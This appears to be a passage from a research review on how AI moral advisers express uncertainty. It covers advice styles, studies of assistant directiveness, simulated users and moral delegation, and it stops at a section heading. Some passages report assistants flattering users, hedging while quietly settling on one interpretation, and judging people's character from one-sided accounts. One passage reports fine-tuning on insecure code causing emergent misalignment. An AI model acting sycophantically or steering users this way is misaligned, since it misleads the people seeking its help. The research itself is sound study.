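Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Quantification*, apply the distinction to professional work and argue that a percentage cannot properly express some kinds of uncertainty. A doctor can use a 70 per cent likelihood of bacterial infection. But suppose a patient keeps coming back with vague, changing complaints that might be signs of domestic abuse. The doctor must decide how to interpret the symptoms, what to record, and whether asking directly would put the patient at risk. In such cases, Delacroix and colleagues want software to widen the doctor's attention, for instance by suggesting that the patient may need more time to talk about life at home.

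Part of the doctor's uncertainty does have a probability, because the abuse is either happening or not, even if nobody can estimate the chances well. People can put numbers on moral doubts too. The guest might be 60 per cent sure that she should tell her friend. Philosophers such as William MacAskill have developed methods for reaching a decision based on how strongly a person believes different moral views. Delacroix and colleagues accept that these methods are principled, but worry that they cut short the conversations in which people work out what they value.

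A more defensible version of their claim is that a number leaves out what the doubt is about. One guest might be only 60 per cent sure because she can't decide whether honesty matters more than her friend's happiness, and another because she suspects herself of jealousy. They need different help, but the percentage is the same for both. Delacroix and colleagues also propose a "contestability indicator" for software that comments on students' essays. It would show which comments concern technical faults and which rest on a disputed cultural interpretation. A moral adviser could similarly label its remarks, so that users can tell a contestable judgement, such as "she has a right to know", from a fact, such as "the wedding is in three weeks".

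### Conversation and moral perception

Delacroix argues that people develop moral perception, the ability to notice what matters morally in a situation, by talking with others who notice different things. A moral insight often begins as a vague unease, which people may dismiss if they have to defend a firm position straight away. Voicing a half-formed thought and working out what it means is easier when the other speaker admits to being unsure. Unions, civic associations and religious communities used to provide places for such conversations, but Delacroix thinks they have declined, while social media rewards certainty. She suggests that specially designed language models could provide some of what people have lost.

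Her argument is philosophical, and she does not test it. The interviews by Ryu and colleagues give it limited support. Some participants valued an adviser that made them consider people they had overlooked, but most thought the adviser that merely withheld judgement was insincere. An adviser's uncertainty probably encourages users to explore a question only when the adviser also gives them something to consider.

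Delacroix's most concrete proposal is an "ensemble interface", which would show replies from several models side by side. Engineers often combine the outputs of several models by voting or averaging, but she would keep the replies separate and explain what led to each. The models could be trained on different texts, chosen to reflect different values or groups. For example, a model trained on sources that put family first might advise the guest to go to the fiancé, while one trained on sources that stress individual choice might advise her to go straight to her friend. The guest would then have less reason to treat either reply as final, and could ask what assumptions lay behind each.

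Cooper and Velásquez took the opposite approach in an experiment where three model agents represented different people affected by a decision. A moderator model merged the agents' objections into a single proposal, which all three accepted in 78 of the 82 debates that reached this stage. This may be a good way to produce a plan, but Cooper and Velásquez warn that the agents' agreement is not the consent of the people affected.

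Showing the answers separately has its own problems. Users may count them like votes, although models can agree just because their training was similar. Seeing opposing views can also harden people's opinions, as in an experiment Delacroix cites by Bail and colleagues (2018), where exposure to opposing political views increased polarisation, particularly among conservatives. The choice of models could also favour one side. Delacroix wants communities of users to share in such decisions and to experiment with how a system expresses doubt, because she thinks no designer can know in advance what will suit them. She doesn't recommend this design for every assistant.

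### The Socratic adviser

*Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) proposes an adviser that would not simply give users a verdict. It would check their facts, concepts and logic, make them aware of their own limitations, and advise them on how to carry out a decision. The aim, as quoted in *AI Moral Enhancement*, is "to help the agent to learn to reason ethically".

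Lara's *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* expanded the idea into a chatbot called SocrAI, which would question users continuously and hold them to empirical, conceptual, logical and ethical standards. It might ask the wedding guest how she knows about the affair, and what "staying out of it" can mean for someone who will be at the ceremony. If she says she would want to be told if she were in her friend's place, it might ask why her friend's case is different. The ethical standard would rule out morally implausible conclusions, however well she argued for them.

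This last check makes it hard for the adviser to stay neutral. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* describes the Socratic assistant as not committed to any ready-made ethical perspective, but judging a conclusion implausible requires some moral standard. An adviser can also steer people with questions, as the persuasive chatbot did in Teng and colleagues' experiment.

Lara and Deckers want their Socratic adviser to help users reason better and so reach better decisions, which it can do by exposing faults in their arguments. Delacroix wants users to notice more and to remain open to other interpretations, even when their argument has no fault. The wedding guest could have accurate facts, clear concepts and a valid argument for silence without imagining how her friend would feel on finding out. She could also imagine this vividly and still reason badly about it, so a good adviser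 would probably need to pursue both aims.

### Three ways of keeping a question open

*Staying with the Uncertainty*, which Delacroix also co-wrote, proposes three modes for a conversational adviser. As their names suggest, a Perspective-Multiplying adviser brings in other people's viewpoints or other ways of understanding the situation. A Tension-Preserving adviser identifies the conflicting values and keeps the user from explaining the conflict away. A Process-Reflecting adviser draws attention to how the user is reasoning. The exchanges below are invented examples, not transcripts from the study. In each, the wedding guest has just said she would rather stay out of it.

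A perspective-multiplying adviser asks the guest how her silence might look to her friend a year into the marriage. The guest replies that she has thought of her friend only as someone she would hurt. "She might also see herself as someone whose friends decided what she could cope with," the adviser says. "From what you know of her, which is closer? And is there anyone else who could tell her?"

In this mode, the adviser asks the guest to imagine other people's positions and check what she imagines against what she knows. She risks mistaking a vivid guess for knowledge, since the adviser has never met her friend.

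A **tension-preserving** adviser helps a wedding guest decide whether to give her friend bad news before the wedding. The adviser says that telling her now would let her choose but take away her last happy weeks before the wedding, while staying silent would preserve those weeks but make part of the choice for her. The guest suggests waiting until after the honeymoon. The adviser replies that this would spare her friend those weeks but bring the news when leaving is much harder, and asks which loss the guest could more easily defend to her.

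Here the guest has to accept that she gives up something valuable whichever option she chooses, and decide what matters more. She may still find a compromise, but the adviser makes her check whether it solves the problem or only postpones it.

**Process-Reflecting.** The guest says again that it is none of her business. The adviser replies, "You've said that twice, both times just after mentioning how angry she would be. If you knew she would thank you, would it still be none of your business?" The guest admits that it wouldn't. The adviser asks what reasons she has to stay silent besides the anger.

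This mode requires the guest to be honest about herself, and it can easily become amateur psychology. A frightened person may still have good reasons for silence, so the adviser asks what those reasons are instead of treating her fear as proof that she is wrong.

### Specific doubts and generic hedges

Most assistants can sound uncertain without using any of these modes. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often prefaced their answers with statements that moral dilemmas have no universally accepted solution, that context may change the judgement, and that the model has no preferences of its own. These statements may be true, but they would fit almost any dilemma, whereas the adviser's remarks in the exchanges above would make little sense outside the guest's situation. Passive sycophancy gives the user just as little to examine, and can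 also assure them, without justification, that any choice is valid.

An adviser can also acknowledge uncertainty and then give advice that ignores it. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) examined 72 replies from GPT, Gemini and Claude models about ambiguous social situations. In 63, the model recommended an action that presupposed one interpretation, often after acknowledging that it was unsure. In one case, the user wondered whether a friend had forgotten a debt or was avoiding it. Gemini hedged and then recommended "a direct, but gentle, conversation", which the study counts as settling on the kinder interpretation.

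That example seems harsh, because asking the friend is a sensible way to find out which interpretation is right. Recommending an action settles the question too early if the action makes sense on only one interpretation. A gentle conversation makes sense whether the friend forgot or is embarrassed, but quietly writing off the debt makes sense in only one of those cases.

Developers can also instruct a model to state what is uncertain. Cooper and Velásquez's method, narration-of-thought, has the model first describe the person making the decision, then list everyone affected and what each has at stake, trace the consequences of each option at least two steps ahead, state what remains uncertain about those consequences, and only then commit to a decision. For the wedding question, the model might write that nobody knows whether the friend already suspects, or whether the fiancé would confess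 if the guest confronted him.

The method ends with a verdict, but it seems that this step can be left out. Cooper and Velásquez tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one instruction removed at a time. Removing the instruction to commit to a verdict had no clear effect on how many affected people or uncertainties the model named, while removing the instruction about uncertainty greatly reduced the number of uncertainties. A developer could therefore keep the first four parts of the method and let the user write the verdict.

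The narrative format may not be essential either. For comparison, the researchers told the models to think in detail from every relevant perspective and state their uncertainty before committing. With this instruction, the two Claude models failed to state any uncertainty in 0 and 4 per cent of cases, compared with 20 to 25 per cent under narration-of-thought. Narration-of-thought, the longer format, did better in other respects, and most models named more affected people with it.

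A larger problem is that Cooper and Velásquez counted any hedge as an uncertainty. One sample output includes "my projections aren't predictions; they're scenarios based on typical consequences", which would fit any decision. Other language models did the counting, with no human raters. The method evidently gets models to express more doubt, but a doubt is useful to the wedding guest only if she can act on it.

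### Does openness fail people in clear cases?

The main objection to advice that preserves uncertainty is that some people need a clear answer. Someone whose partner tracks her location and restricts her friendships may not benefit from considering several perspectives. The strongest empirical support for this objection comes from *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026), which compared four models' replies to 11,565 posts on the Reddit forum r/relationship_advice with the top-voted human comment on each post.

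When a poster described her partner's behaviour, the top comment began, "This is textbook abuse. Leave," while a model asked whether she had tried talking openly with him about how it made her feel. The models used terms such as "gaslighting" and "red flags" about as often as the commenters did, but less often told people what to do. Van Nuenen calls this pattern "recognition without authorization".

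The main measure was the "leave ratio", which is the number of words such as "leave" and "divorce" divided by the combined number of those words and words such as "stay" and "communicate".

| Leave ratio | Top comment | Average of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| All 11,565 posts | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| 891 posts that all four models classified as involving harm | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| 153 posts with the strongest consensus for leaving | 0.87 | 0.46 |

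The paper's abstract describes the last row as models recommending exit "at roughly half the human rate", but the ratio counts words, not recommendations. "Leave tonight, stay with your sister and work on a safety plan" would score only a third, because "stay" and "work on" count as words for staying. The broad difference is still real. Two people compared 50 pairs of replies, and whenever both saw a clear difference in how strongly the replies favoured leaving, they agreed on which reply favoured it more.

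Van Nuenen concludes that the models applied a ceiling to their advice however clear the situation was, but the figures fit a weaker conclusion. The leave ratio rose by about half between all posts and the strongest-consensus posts for both commenters and models, so the models did respond to the case, but from a much lower starting point. The high human figure in the last row also partly reflects how van Nuenen chose the posts, since at least 70 per cent of the comments on each had to use the language of leaving.

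The forum isn't a standard of good advice, and van Nuenen does not treat it as one. Its votes reward certainty, and its members hear only one side of a story and cannot check whether the poster can afford to leave or would be safe doing so. Members agreed most often when a post matched a familiar pattern, such as controlling behaviour, but those posts may not have described the most serious situations. Van Nuenen queried the models in January 2026 and chose them for low cost rather than capability, so stronger assistants may behave differently.

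The models weren't using an uncertainty-preserving style either. Couples counselling and a conversation about boundaries assume that the relationship will continue, so suggesting them implies a position that the reply doesn't state. However, one finding does count directly against using Perspective-Multiplying everywhere. Two of the models used phrases such as "understand his perspective" 10 and 32 times as often as the commenters did. Imagining how others see things could help in the wedding case, but a woman with a controlling partner may have spent years being told to see things his way.

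### When should an adviser take a position?

The best reply to the objection is that an adviser should be open about what is uncertain in the particular case and plain about the rest. If a husband monitors his wife's phone and times her trips to the shop, an adviser should say plainly that he has no right to, and that she doesn't need his permission to see her friends. What she should do next may be uncertain, because it depends on her money, her safety and where she could go. She needs help to find these things out, and the adviser can point her to people who can protect her.

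Even the doctor in Delacroix and colleagues' example fits this reply. The doctor knows that abuse would be wrong but is unsure whether it is happening and how to ask about it without increasing the danger.

A new fact can settle a question that was open before. Suppose the wedding guest learns that the fiancé has a serious sexually transmitted infection and is hiding it. Her friend's health is at risk, and delay could do permanent damage. An adviser that kept weighing honesty against a happy wedding would fail both women. It should say that her friend needs to know soon, and help the guest work out who should tell her and how.

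An adviser may also give its view on an open question if the user asks for it. Refusing can seem evasive, and the user can at least challenge a stated opinion. But people tend to follow a recommendation even when it comes without reasons, so the adviser would do better to wait until the user has set out her own reasons, then give its view and explain which consideration was decisive and what would change its mind.

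All this requires a model to identify what kind of case it is dealing with. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* recommends adapting the adviser's manner to the situation and making it more protective when words such as "suicide" or "despair" appear. That would catch some emergencies, but it could miss a woman who says her husband times her shopping, because she may not use any such words. Van Nuenen's four models often disagreed about what kind of problem a post described. In one post, a 19-year-old with severe anxiety about large groups said her boyfriend insisted that she spend every weekend with his family, and only one model classified this as a violation of her boundaries.

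Models also adapt poorly when a user's preferences are uncertain. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tested whether eight models chose a suitable conversational strategy. They did so about 83 per cent of the time when the user's preferences were clear, but only 37 per cent of the time when those preferences were uncertain. The study did not cover moral questions, but an adviser that misjudges what a user wants may well misjudge how much help she needs with a moral decision.

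### False balance and the need to act

An adviser that looks for tension can make a one-sided question seem evenly balanced. In the hit-and-run dilemma that Ryu and colleagues used, loyalty to a friend conflicts with justice for the innocent worker on trial. Justice matters more here because the worker could go to prison for something he did not do. But if the adviser gives each value a paragraph of equal length and warmth, the user may conclude that they carry equal weight. A Tension-Preserving adviser can acknowledge that betraying a friend is a real loss and still make clear that imprisoning an innocent man would be worse.

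Open questions also leave the work to the user, who may be tired, frightened or short of time. If the wedding guest is still unsure on the day, she will in effect have decided to stay silent, and her friend will marry without knowing. Delacroix's ideal adviser is patient with moral thinking that wanders, but that suits a person with no deadline better than one who has three weeks to decide.

The adviser can reduce this burden without choosing for her. It can ask which of her doubts she could resolve before the wedding, and suggest that she stop investigating the others. It can help her set a deadline for deciding. It can also look for a step that makes sense whichever way she is leaning, such as telling the fiancé that she knows and giving him a week to confess. Once she has decided to speak, she may want help with her opening sentence more than another reason to reconsider.

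## What did a direct comparison of six advice styles find?

*Staying with the Uncertainty* (Greco, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three advice styles that preserve uncertainty with three other styles. The three uncertainty-preserving styles differed in the quality of engagement they sustained, but not in how much they led users to revise their stance. Language models played both the users and the advisers, and some simulated users react to an adviser quite differently from real ones. The finding is therefore weak evidence of how people would respond, but it is a good reason to measure engagement in experiments with people.

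### How the comparison worked

Greco and colleagues gave a language model a persona, a description of the person it should play. This simulated user filled in a questionnaire before and after discussing an ethical dilemma with an adviser. The adviser followed one of six styles: Perspective-Multiplying, Tension-Preserving, Process-Reflecting, persuasive, sycophantic or baseline. The last three were controls, and the baseline adviser presumably had no special strategy.

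Simulation allows some comparisons that would be difficult with people. Suppose a simulated wedding guest rates telling her friend at 3 out of 7, talks to a Tension-Preserving adviser, then gives a 4. Researchers can delete that conversation and restart the same persona with the sycophantic adviser. A person would remember the first conversation, as Ryu and colleagues' participants presumably did when they tried three styles in turn. Simulated conversations are also cheap, so Greco and colleagues could try several models as users and two persona formats.

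The abstract gives the direction of the findings but no effect sizes, so "differed in engagement" could describe a large gap or a slight one. It also does not name the models or the dilemmas.

### Equal revision, unequal engagement

Stance change alone would not have shown the difference in engagement. For example, two simulated wedding guests might both shift their stance from 3 to 4, but one might ask what she would say if the bride wanted to know how long she had kept quiet, while the other might reply "I suppose so" five times.

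The finding compares the uncertainty-preserving modes, so it doesn't establish whether they changed users' stances less than the persuasive adviser did, or as much. Equal amounts of revision can also go in opposite directions. For example, if one mode moved users from 3 to 5 and another moved them from 3 to 1, both would have produced two points of change.

Greco and colleagues also found that all six styles produced distinguishable conversational patterns. This was worth checking because models do not always follow the style they are given. In Ryu and colleagues' study, for example, the flattering adviser left the decision to the user about as often as the adviser meant to specialise in doing so. This result is the one from Greco and colleagues' study most likely to hold outside the simulation, because the advisers were real language models of the kind that people consult. However, an adviser's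 later replies depend on what the user writes, and a person who sends a very short message and changes the subject may make it harder for the adviser to keep to its style.

It is less safe to assume that the differences in engagement would carry over to real people. Language models usually respond to whatever the previous message raised. A simulated guest asked about her friend's point of view will probably write a thoughtful paragraph about it, while a tired person might ignore the question. If so, different advice styles would almost automatically produce different conversations with simulated users, even if real people responded to them all in much the same way.

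People can also lose interest, as some of Ryu and colleagues' participants did with the two sycophantic advisers, but a simulated user that has to complete a set number of turns cannot leave early. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), which used simulated users to test the safety of chatbots, gave the model playing the user the current turn number, the total number of turns, and an emotional course to follow at each stage. It also instructed the model not to repeat earlier ideas without adding some nuance, though real people repeat themselves a lot. These instructions are sensible for a stress test, but in a study of engagement they would partly create what the researchers wanted to measure.

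Simulation can restrict the adviser too. *BayesBench* (2026) had simulated users discuss social conflicts with a model. The researchers told the model to ask questions and point out things the user might be missing, but not to offer solutions or draft messages, because that would derail the simulated user. Yet the wedding guest may want help with a difficult message once she has made up her mind. An experiment with this restriction could not test whether drafting the message would make her reconsider.

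### Disagreement between personas and hedging within them

People disagree about hard dilemmas, so a good set of simulated users should too. Greco and colleagues found that no single model was the best simulator. Open models, which anyone can download and run, reproduced human ambiguity through differences between personas. Closed models, which are available only through a company's service, did so through hedging within each persona.

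A made-up example shows why the difference matters. Suppose simulated users rate telling the friend on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers ask each persona many times, starting afresh each time. In simulator A, half the personas always answer 2 and the other half always answer 6. In simulator B, every persona answers 2 half the time and 6 half the time. Both simulators give the same pooled answers, half 2s and half 6s. But the personas in simulator A hold firm, opposing views, while those in simulator B answer as if at random.

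Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, use two measures that separate these cases. "Susceptibility" (S) measures how much answers vary between personas. To calculate it, they average each persona's repeated answers to a question, take the standard deviation of those averages across personas, and average the result over all questions. "Robustness" (R) measures how steady each persona's answers are when a question is repeated. They take the standard deviation of each persona's answers to each question, average it over all personas and questions to get σ̄, and report R = 1/σ̄.

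| | Simulator A (firm, opposed personas) | Simulator B (every persona wavers) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled answers | Half 2, half 6 | Half 2, half 6 |
| Standard deviation of the pooled answers | 2 | 2 |
| Between personas (S) | 2 | 0 |
| Within personas (σ̄) | 0 | 2 |
| Robustness (R = 1/σ̄) | Infinite | 0.5 |
| Average change if asked again, with no conversation | 0 | 2 |

For a single question, the variance of the pooled answers equals the variance of the persona averages plus the average variance within personas. The total is 4 in both simulators, but it comes entirely from differences between persona averages in A (4 + 0) and entirely from variance within personas in B (0 + 4), so the total alone is not enough to tell the two kinds of simulator apart.

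The last row of the table matters most for a study of advice. Half the personas in simulator B would change their answers by 4 points when asked again, even without advice. A researcher who compared one answer before the conversation with one after it would record an average change of 2 points and might attribute it to the adviser. To avoid this, researchers can ask each question several times at both stages, or include personas that answer twice without a conversation. Letting the model see its earlier answers would also reduce the noise, but might bias it toward repeating them.

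Repetition is also needed to tell the two simulators apart. If each persona answered only once, the estimate of S would be about 2 in both. With ten answers per persona, the number Costa and Vicente collected, the estimate for simulator B would be about 0.6 instead of 0, because its averages would still differ a little by chance.

The human answers used as the standard have the same problem. Surveys generally ask each person once, so an even split could come from people with firm views, people who are torn, or a mixture. A simulator could therefore match the split without matching how consistently individuals answer. Real people probably fall somewhere between A and B, and researchers could find out where by asking the same people about the same dilemma on several days.

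A simulator also doesn't become more realistic just because its personas differ more. Costa and Vicente had language models answer a 30-item questionnaire on moral values as each of 100 personas, such as "a senior tour guide specialized in Himalayan flora". They then trained four models on code with security flaws, which can make models misbehave on unrelated tasks. S rose by 70 per cent on average, but the increase came with more extreme answers rather than richer characters. The share of GPT-4o's answers at either end of the scale rose from 19 to 73 per cent. Robustness fell by 75 per cent on average, and even training on secure code reduced it by 60 per cent. Anyone who fine-tunes a model to play users should therefore check whether its personas still give steady answers.

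Both measures also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Costa and Vicente kept it at a low 0.1. A higher temperature would tend to make the same personas' answers vary more, so part of a persona's apparent uncertainty may come from the researcher's choice of setting.

Wavering between answers is also different from being undecided. A persona in simulator B sounds sure each time it answers, even when it contradicts its previous answer. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that people often decline to choose when a dilemma is closely balanced, whereas language models almost never do, even when the task allows it. This is a problem for research on staying with uncertainty, because a person may end a good conversation by saying she still doesn't know, and simulated users that rarely say so would make this outcome look less common than it is.

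A model can come closer to people's moral preferences even without personas. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026) measured models' uncertainty about moral dilemmas with entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. Entropy splits into two parts, much as variance does. Mutual information is the part removed by knowing which persona is answering, and conditional entropy is the part that remains. The pooled answers have 1 bit of entropy in both of our simulators, but knowing the persona removes all of it in A and none of it in B.

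Kwon and colleagues applied the split to random variation inside a model rather than to personas. They used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model, while the models were answering. Total entropy rose, mainly because mutual information rose, and the models' decisions matched human preferences significantly better. This may help make a model less overconfident, but the randomly altered versions of a model do not correspond to different people. A closer match with human answers therefore does not by itself show that a simulator represents individuals well.

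### Trait lists and life stories

Greco and colleagues wrote personas both as lists of traits (declarative) and as life stories (narrative). Declarative personas better captured the diversity of people's initial stances, while narrative personas revised their beliefs more realistically.

A declarative persona for the wedding guest might read, "Nurse, 34. Values honesty more than loyalty. Dislikes conflict. Open to other views." A narrative one might read, "When you were nineteen, all your parents' friends knew about your father's affair, and none of them told your mother. You were angry with them for years, although you never told her either."

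The abstract does not explain why the formats performed differently, but the two examples suggest a possible reason. The trait list almost determines the guest's first answer. If another list puts loyalty above honesty, that persona will probably answer differently, so varied lists produce varied stances. The story gives reasons for either answer, so a model may choose the one it would have given without the story. Personas with quite different lives would then start out with similar stances.

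The story may be more useful once the conversation begins. If the adviser asks how silence might look to the friend a year later, the guest can remember her mother and see her own reluctance differently, perhaps without completely changing her mind. With the trait list, she has little to connect the question to. She can repeat that she values honesty, or follow the instruction to be open to other views and give way at once, but people don't usually reconsider in either of these ways.

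This explanation is a guess, and simpler ones are possible. Life stories tend to be longer than trait lists and may contain different information, so the difference could come from the personas' length or content rather than their format. Researchers could test this by writing the same facts in both formats. They could also add an explicit statement of values to each life story to see whether this restores the initial diversity without making the later revisions worse, in which case there would be no need to choose between the formats.

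Judging whether a simulated user is "more realistic" also requires a human standard, but experiments with people have produced different results. A simulated user that changed its mind a third of the time would look realistic compared with the people in Tamura and colleagues' study, but far too suggestible compared with those in Ryu and colleagues' study, who hardly ever changed their minds. The best comparison would be with people who discussed the same dilemmas with the same advisers.

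### Do simulated users react as real users do?

A study of advice styles depends on how users react when an adviser agrees or disagrees with them. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) tested whether simulated users react like real ones, using WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. Huang selected conversations in which the assistant explicitly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. A simulator received each conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message, which Huang compared with the real user's message.

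| How often the user pushed back | Real users | A GPT-based simulator |
|---|---|---|
| After a challenge | 20.5% | 27.1% |
| After an endorsement | 8.2% | 27.1% |
| After a challenge, if the assistant was judged right / wrong | 19% / 24% | 21% / 49% |
| After an endorsement, if the assistant was judged right / wrong | 7% / 12% | 16% / 58% |

Real users pushed back more than twice as often when the assistant challenged them as when it endorsed them, but a challenge made no difference to how often this simulator pushed back. The gap between challenge and endorsement was about 12 percentage points smaller in the simulation than among real users, with an interval from 8 to 17 points. Part of this difference depends on how pushback is defined. After a challenge, the simulator often restated its request with phrases such as "I meant", and about half of these messages were polite insistence. Counting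 these as pushback reduced the difference to between 5 and 8 points.

The simulator responded mainly to whether the assistant was right. The bottom row is the most worrying result for research on sycophancy. When the assistant wrongly endorsed the user's position, simulated users objected 58 per cent of the time, while real users objected 12 per cent of the time. An experiment with this simulator could make sycophantic advice look fairly harmless, because simulated users would keep correcting an adviser that real people would believe.

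On a moral question, a simulator like this might respond to whether the adviser's verdict matches the one the underlying model would give. Suppose the model would say that the wedding guest should tell her friend. A persona who wants to stay silent might then accept advice to speak up too easily, and argue with an adviser who supports her silence. Researchers would attribute these reactions to the guest when they came mostly from the model. Huang's results do not show that this happens with moral advice, since the study covered users' stated positions in general. The study also included only users who replied, so it missed anyone who left in annoyance.

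Another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude did not have this fault and responded to challenge and endorsement much as real users did. Giving the first simulator examples of real users' replies did not fix the fault, so careful instructions may not make up for an unsuitable model. Huang advises measuring this sensitivity for each simulator, which fits Greco and colleagues' finding that no model was best overall.

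Other research is more encouraging about simulation. *SimulatorArena* (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people used a language model for maths tutoring or to write a document. When simulators had a profile of the user's background and writing style, their ratings of the assistants agreed fairly well with people's own. Spearman's ρ, a rank correlation, was 0.7 on both tasks, where 1 would mean an identical order.

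That level of agreement makes such simulators useful for deciding which assistants to test on people, but it may not extend to moral advice. A maths student and a simulator can both detect a mistake in an explanation, but the quality of moral advice is harder to recognise. A simulator that predicted people's ratings perfectly would also reproduce their preference for the approving chatbot in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' experiment.

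How good a simulator is therefore depends on its purpose. *Sim4IA-Bench* (2025) makes this point about training and evaluation, and describes several ways to compare simulated users with real ones. Researchers can compare overall patterns, such as message length or the mix of questions and statements, or show judges a human conversation and a simulated one side by side. A simulator could pass either test even if its stated stance changes for different reasons than people's stances do.

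A large number of simulated conversations also cannot make up for a poor simulator. With ten thousand runs of one model, researchers can estimate very precisely how that model behaves as a user, and even a trivial difference between advice styles may be statistically significant. But all the runs share any biases the model has, so a margin of error calculated from them does not account for the possibility that people would respond differently.

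*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) tests simulators more directly, by training a separate assistant with each one and having people use the assistants and say which they prefer. A similar study of moral advice could use simulations to choose the two or three most promising styles, then test those on people, measuring reflection instead of preference.

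Researchers could also apply Huang's method to the six styles. They would record people discussing a dilemma with each adviser, cut each conversation off after one of the adviser's messages, and have a simulator write the next reply. The simulator might predict people's replies to the Tension-Preserving adviser well but produce far more objections to the sycophantic one than people do. Researchers could then use it to refine Tension-Preserving advice, but its comparison of the two styles would be unreliable.

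## Which styles do today's assistants show when asked for moral advice?

Most assistants that researchers have tested respond reassuringly to personal dilemmas and usually recommend a course of action, even when they express uncertainty. But on some dilemmas, an assistant gives the opposite advice if the user mentions the same considerations in a different order. No single advice style describes this mixture, partly because the mixture varies with what users ask for.

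### What do users ask for?

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, sorted people's personal questions by their subject and by how much of the answer the user leaves to the model. A user who wants the model to supply an interpretation, verdict, decision or text is treating it as an "oracle". The alternative is to ask for help in working out the answer. The wedding guest could do either, as these invented examples show:

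| What the user wants | Asking for the answer | Asking for help with it |
|---|---|---|
| To understand someone | Interpreter: "Is he sorry, or only scared?" | Contextualizer: "What might explain how he's acting?" |
| A moral judgement | Evaluator: "Am I a bad friend if I keep quiet?" | Deliberator: "What can people say for and against keeping quiet?" |
| A choice of action | Decision-maker: "Should I tell her?" | Strategist: "What are my options?" |
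| Something to send | Ghost-writer: "Write her a message." | Editor: "Make my draft kinder." |

The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify about 69,000 prompts from two public collections, WildChat (2023 to 2024) and ThoughtTrace (2026). Many prompts fitted none of the eight roles. Among the prompts that fitted a role, users asked for the answer in more than 90 per cent of questions about beliefs, such as what someone meant or whether an act was wrong, and in roughly half of requests about what to do or write.

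The 90 per cent figure is weaker evidence of deference than it seems. People normally raise a moral question by asking for a verdict, such as "Was I unfair to her?", and hardly anyone would ask a friend which factors might affect the answer. People can also argue with the verdict they asked for.

In a preregistered experiment, 520 people discussed a decision they were unsure about. They asked for an answer in 20.0 per cent of their messages when they knew they were talking to a model, compared with 11.1 per cent when they thought they were talking to another participant. This "participant" was really a language model playing a person, so its way of writing may explain some of the difference.

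Requests for answers seem to be becoming more common, at least among regular users. Fifty-two people who used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters donated data on 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. The share of messages that asked for answers rose over time (r = 0.80 across three-month periods), though this correlation measures how steady the rise was, not how large.

Most donors misjudged which role they used most, and only 12 named it correctly. After seeing the analysis, 19 said they intended to rely less on the model for answers. One asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" But few wanted an adviser that never gives direction. When the researchers asked how a model should respond to personal questions, 24 chose an equal balance between direction and help with their own thinking, 22 leaned towards help with thinking, and 6 leaned towards being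 told what to do.

An adviser's style may also affect what people ask it. Cheng, Lam and colleagues analysed messages from a three-week study in which 1,015 people regularly talked to a chatbot that affirmed them, challenged them or, in the balanced version, did neither. Users asked for answers in 5.4 per cent of messages to the affirming chatbot, 5.5 per cent to the challenging one and 4.4 per cent to the balanced one. This small difference suggests that people ask for answers more often when an adviser either affirms or challenges them. Over the three weeks, people increasingly asked the affirming chatbot to interpret their lives and the challenging one to judge them.

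### How often do people hand over their moral judgement?

Routinely letting a model settle one's moral questions is very different from asking it for one verdict. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this routine reliance in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, Claude models classified the conversations.

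One measure covered users who delegate moral judgements to the model. The researchers rated a case as moderate if the user regularly relied on the model to decide what was right, and as severe if they did so systematically, for example by writing "I only trust your ethical guidance". Severe cases made up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, but this figure also includes conversations in which the model encouraged false beliefs or the user left important decisions and messages to the model.

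In the moderate and severe cases of moral delegation, users typically asked questions such as "am I wrong?" and rarely challenged the reply. The model often judged people's character from the user's account alone, calling partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". The wedding guest could easily get a similar verdict on the fiancé, which would do little to help her work out what she owes her friend.

Sharma and colleagues found no user who had visibly adopted a moral judgement at odds with their own values, but their method could detect this only if the user said so in the same conversation. They did find people who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted and said things like "it wasn't me".

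In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. They also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed too.

### Hedging and directing in the same reply

*What Did They Mean?* collected 72 replies to ambiguous social situations from GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash in March 2025. In 63 of them, the model recommended an action that presupposed one interpretation. The study also counted 63 replies that used words such as "maybe" but still built the answer around a single favoured interpretation. At least 54 replies (63 + 63 − 72) must have done both, so the models usually hedged and directed the user in the same reply.

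The models combined these patterns in different proportions. Gemini recommended such an action in all 24 of its replies, GPT-4o in 23 and Claude in 16, while Claude hedged around one interpretation in 22. These counts are rough, because one researcher did all the coding and some of the figures conflict. The study reports that 9 replies preserved uncertainty and showed none of these patterns, but the counts for each model allow at most 3 such replies in total.

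Assistants' directive style is partly a default that instructions can change. Cheng, Lam and colleagues had newer models first guess whether a user wanted a fast answer, lasting understanding, or to figure it out themselves. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed "fast answer" 49 to 58 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 8 per cent for four smaller open models. Telling a model that the user wanted to work out the answer made its replies consistently less directive.

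Users may not immediately welcome less directive advice. When 200 crowdworkers compared directive replies with replies from models trained to be less directive, they preferred the directive ones but thought the less directive ones would better help them develop their own interpretation.

### A narrow range of manner

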